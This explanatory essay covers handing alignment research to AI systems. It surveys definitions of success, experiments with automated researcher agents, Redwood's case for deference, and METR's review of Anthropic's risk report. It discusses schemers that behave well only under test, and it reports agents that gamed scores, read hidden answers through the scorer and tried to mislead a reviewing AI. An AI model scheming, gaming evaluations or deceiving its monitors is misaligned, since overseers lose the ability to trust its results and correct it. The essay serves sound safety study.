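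## Handing alignment research to AI when the problem has no agreed statement

Researchers in AI *alignment* try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Unlike the councillors, who ended up with two exact definitions of fairness to choose between, these researchers have no exact definitions of their goal. They disagree about what would count as a solution, partly because people's intentions are vague and partly because nobody knows which failures will matter most in systems that don't exist yet.

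Alignment failures may also stay hidden. An AI that *schemes*, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues a goal, has a reason to behave well during testing, so developers would see good test results whether or not it was scheming. They also can't give the AI real power and wait to see what happens, because the damage could be irreversible.

The AI being judged may even help with the judging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and it includes a review of that assessment by Claude, the company's own AI.

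### Three definitions of success

One approach is to list known failures and measure how much of each one a training method removes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this for ten failures, including deception and giving in to prompts designed to get around an AI's rules. For each test they calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

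If a model avoids deception in 50% of cases before training and 91% afterward, the method has closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score (41 of 50 percentage points). The researchers don't claim that a perfect score would mean alignment was solved. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the work, calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging" and says benchmarks can quantify common failures.

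Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, want alignment research to estimate the probability that the next AI is scheming. The estimate has to be both low and calibrated, meaning that if researchers gave many AIs a 2% chance of scheming, about 2% of them should turn out to be schemers. Researchers can't check calibration from a single AI, because a 2% estimate is compatible with the AI scheming or not.

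Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* asks what an AI must be like before people can let it manage these risks for them. It must be *corrigible*, which roughly means that it lets the people in charge correct it. It must also be wise and capable enough to make its successors better at the job than it is. The essay calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference".

The three definitions can give different verdicts on the same result:

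| Result | Known failures mostly gone? | Calibrated, low estimate of scheming? | Fit to take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method removes nearly all deception on every public test | Yes | No, since a scheming AI could pass the tests | Unknown |
| Developers establish that an AI isn't scheming, but it has poor judgment about strategy | Unknown | Yes | No |
| An AI is wise and corrigible, but strangers can trick it into breaking minor rules, and nobody can show that it isn't scheming | No | No | Yes |

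The AI in the second row would never betray its developers, but it might sincerely advise them to release a dangerous successor. Bowkis and colleagues partly allow for this. If the next AI will also do alignment research, they want an estimate of whether people can assess that research well enough to judge its successor. This requirement still concerns what people can assess, whereas Redwood's definition concerns how good the AI's decisions are.

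Alignment researchers mostly want the same outcome, whereas residents who disagree about a bypass may want different ones. The researchers disagree about facts, such as how likely scheming is and whether a fairly wise AI would build a wiser one, so evidence could bring their definitions of the problem closer together. But they first need to agree on how to judge that evidence.

### Judging research one could not have done

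In 2022, Jan Leike proposed building an AI that does alignment research about as well as people do. People would evaluate its work, with AI help where needed, and then use that work to align the AI's successors. Wentworth expects the bottleneck to be whoever commissions the research. He thinks that person may accept bad work, like the client who ordered seven perpendicular lines.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he describes three types:

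- **Number-go-up** research aims to improve a clear measure, such as the share of a model's answers that are true.
- **Normal science** includes experiments and mathematics. Evaluators ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes or whether a proof is correct.
- **Conceptual research** has neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on, so evaluators mostly have to think about it. Carlsmith's examples from other fields include philosophy and futurism, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

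Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing that part to AI. Conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate, and deciding what "aligned" should mean seems to be conceptual research. Writing the problem statement may therefore be one of the last jobs that people can safely delegate.

Carlsmith thinks people can have help evaluating conceptual work, and that they can examine the work itself or the process that produced it. For example, developers could study how an AI behaves on questions they can check and use this to predict its behavior on questions they can't. These experiments are normal science, and AI systems could do a vast number of them before anyone relied on the systems' conceptual work.

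He acknowledges that AI help with examining the work directly has limits. For example, he thinks it seems hard to help average crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory. Examining the process instead requires someone to predict whether an AI that behaves well on the questions people can check will also behave well on the others, and nobody can test that prediction directly. This is still more manageable than judging thousands of philosophical arguments, because people have to make the prediction only once for each AI rather than once for each argument.

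In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer responded to the worry that AI would produce work nobody could grade. He proposed training AI systems to form beliefs as well as the best human researchers do and to report their findings honestly. If this worked, people wouldn't need to start with correct opinions about alignment, because the AI could reach better ones through research. This is like hiring a scientist for a good record and good habits when you can't check every result. The proposal has the same gap as Carlsmith's, because those habits might not extend to questions where the AI's training never rewarded getting the right answer.

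Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes and others reply that Wentworth's argument proves too much. If people can't recognize a good idea when they see one, research by humans alone is doomed too, because researchers have to decide which of their colleagues' ideas to build on.

This is a good reply to anybody who would leave alignment to human researchers, but it doesn't show that handing the work to AI will succeed. Someone who thinks that people can't recognize good ideas could conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet. Wentworth could also answer that people get better at recognizing good ideas as they understand more, and that they gain understanding by doing research themselves. If so, human research might slowly make people better judges, while delegating it would not.

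### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI research may contain errors that are harder to notice than human ones, even if the AI isn't scheming. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In one of their examples, an AI names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A reviewer who read only the results would have no reason to check the file names.

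Research can also mislead when every individual result is correct. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is scheming. It takes five tests, each of which catches half of all schemers and never accuses an innocent AI, and it passes them all. If the tests miss schemers independently, a schemer passes all five with probability 1/32. The chance that this AI is a schemer is then

(0.2 × 1/32) / (0.2 × 1/32 + 0.8) ≈ 0.8%

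Now suppose that one schemer in five can recognize all five tests and behave well in them. The other schemers each pass any one test with probability 37.5%, independently, so each test still catches half of all schemers. But a schemer now passes all five about 20.6% of the time, and the chance that this AI is a schemer is about 4.9%, roughly six times the earlier figure. The researchers could have reported every test accurately and still reached the wrong overall estimate, because they didn't know the tests shared a weakness.

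AIs that do research could make this worse, since copies of one model tend to share blind spots. They can also produce so many studies that nobody can work out which ones depend on the same assumptions.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. But a mistaken belief that a powerful AI is safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone could correct it.

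The argument is strongest for the first AI capable of causing such a catastrophe. Less capable systems do provide feedback. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents. Researchers can learn a lot from failures of that size, though they still have to guess which lessons will apply to a more capable system.

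### Experiments with a measurable target

Leike's team at Anthropic has had more success with alignment research that it can score.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find a way for a weak model to train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by the *performance gap recovered*. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

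Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent new methods, submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring system, and work for a combined 800 hours. Even so, the difference is very large, and the researchers had expected several of the successful approaches to fail.

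The agents' ideas were less successful elsewhere. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and coding tasks. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. The researchers also adapted one of the top ideas to train a much larger model with Anthropic's production system. It improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance, though they suspect they hadn't adapted it well.

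The agents also gamed the score. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, selected lucky runs and used the scoring system to learn some of the hidden answers. On the coding task, the student was supposed to learn from the weak teacher which programs were correct, but the agents ran the programs to find out. That is a sensible way to check a program, though it doesn't help with the intended problem of learning from a teacher that knows less than the student. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

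The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This supports Leike's plan for research of this kind. But the researchers could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers. People supervising an AI that knows more than they do wouldn't have those answers, so they couldn't use the score to choose a training method. They would have to trust that a method that worked on small models would also work on that AI.

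Chen and colleagues moved closer to practical alignment work. For each of the ten failures they studied, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on a small model. The score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives a low score to a method that does poorly on any one of them. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is about 57%. The system also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

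The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for *sycophancy* (agreeing with users when they are wrong) to 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. All ten methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to larger models. In longer conversations with an AI auditor, the trained models nearly always behaved better than the originals.

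The agents outperformed 28 experienced human researchers, who had contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a second comparison, agents given a human idea as a starting point did no better than agents that chose their own.

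This is some evidence against Wentworth's view, since human understanding of the *solution* wasn't the bottleneck. But people had already chosen the ten failures, selected and checked the benchmarks, and decided which methods counted as cheating. These choices mattered, because improvements from training against just one benchmark did not carry over to other tests. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that the bottleneck is moving from finding and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which means that more of the human work is now stating the problem.

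A poor evaluation could easily reward the wrong behavior. If every user in a sycophancy test held a false belief, a model could get a perfect score by contradicting everyone. Someone would have to think to include users who were right. Chen and colleagues also point out that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents without a score to improve. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes this limit clearer.

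Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated the benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the winning methods came from a detected attempt to cheat. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

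Another experiment tested whether a weaker AI could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and in 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioral audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used this audit to choose among its attempts, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

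Cotra writes, more broadly, that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Testing on unseen benchmarks, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this worry but can't remove it, because an AI that recognizes tests in general could also recognize a new one.

### When to let the AI decide

Redwood Research uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Its essay argues that checking everything will become too slow as AI improves, and that developers who insist on it will fall behind. It also argues that beyond some level of capability, people won't be able to control the AI anyway. If there is no time for a slower approach, Redwood thinks deference is probably the best option left, but it describes the risks as huge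 and would much prefer more time.

It recommends deferring to the least capable AI that can do the job, not to one much smarter than top human experts, because smarter systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. The first AI doesn't have to be perfect if it is good enough to improve itself and its successors. People can also keep some decisions at first. For example, if an AI does excellent technical research but makes poor strategic choices, people could handle strategy until a later AI is good enough.

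Redwood's author personally estimates the chance of success at perhaps more than 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over other risks. Most of the difficulty is in getting that good start. The author mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming and that the AI doesn't behave differently when it notices a test. Without those assumptions, it would be much harder to know whether the AI was ready.

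Evidence that an AI is ready to take over alignment research would have to cover both its motives and its judgment. Good behavior in tests isn't enough to establish its motives, so developers would also want to examine its internal workings for signs of a hidden goal. They would also want to show that their methods can find such a goal in models where they have deliberately planted one.

Researchers could test an AI's judgment on questions that look impossible to check but aren't. Suppose they ask it to predict the results of 200 experiments that nobody has run, with a probability for each prediction, and then run 40 of the experiments, chosen at random. If about 80% of its "80% likely" predictions come true, and it predicts better than the human researchers do, its judgment about experiments deserves some trust. This still wouldn't show that it can decide when to delay a powerful new model,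 because a developer might see only a few decisions of that kind and learn too late which ones were wrong.

The essay admits that an AI might be hard to evaluate for this role even where it can be improved. The AI systems in charge could then face the same problem as the people who appointed them, and not know how much work their successors still needed.

### An outside review of a safety claim

Companies already have to judge whether their models are safe enough to use, without an agreed definition of alignment. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides its case about misalignment into separate claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them act against people undetected. Others are that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from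 several kinds of misalignment.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

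A bank could reach a similar verdict about a new cashier. If the till holds only $50, the bank can be confident that the cashier can't steal much, even if it knows nothing about the cashier's honesty. It can no longer be confident of this once the cashier has the keys to the vault. METR's reason for accepting Anthropic's conclusion will likewise get weaker as the models improve.

The verdict also depends on a different definition of success, which counts a scheming AI as low-risk if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The same AI would fail the test that Bowkis and colleagues propose, and by Redwood's standard it would be unfit to take over alignment research. Low risk may be all that matters when deciding whether to use a model this month, but someone deciding whether to let the model align its successor would need to know much more.

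Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result means little if the same methods would probably have produced it for a dangerous model. The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who knew as much about AI as METR's reviewers, but had only the public report, would have been misled about the monitoring.

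The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it did neither. METR says the company's feedback led only to minor changes and didn't alter any conclusions. Still, a company with a veto can influence what the public learns from outside experts without using it, since reviewers may soften criticism in advance.

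Reviews can also change the case they assess. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report. The second covered revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make.

METR had extensive access to private data when it reviewed a different part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.
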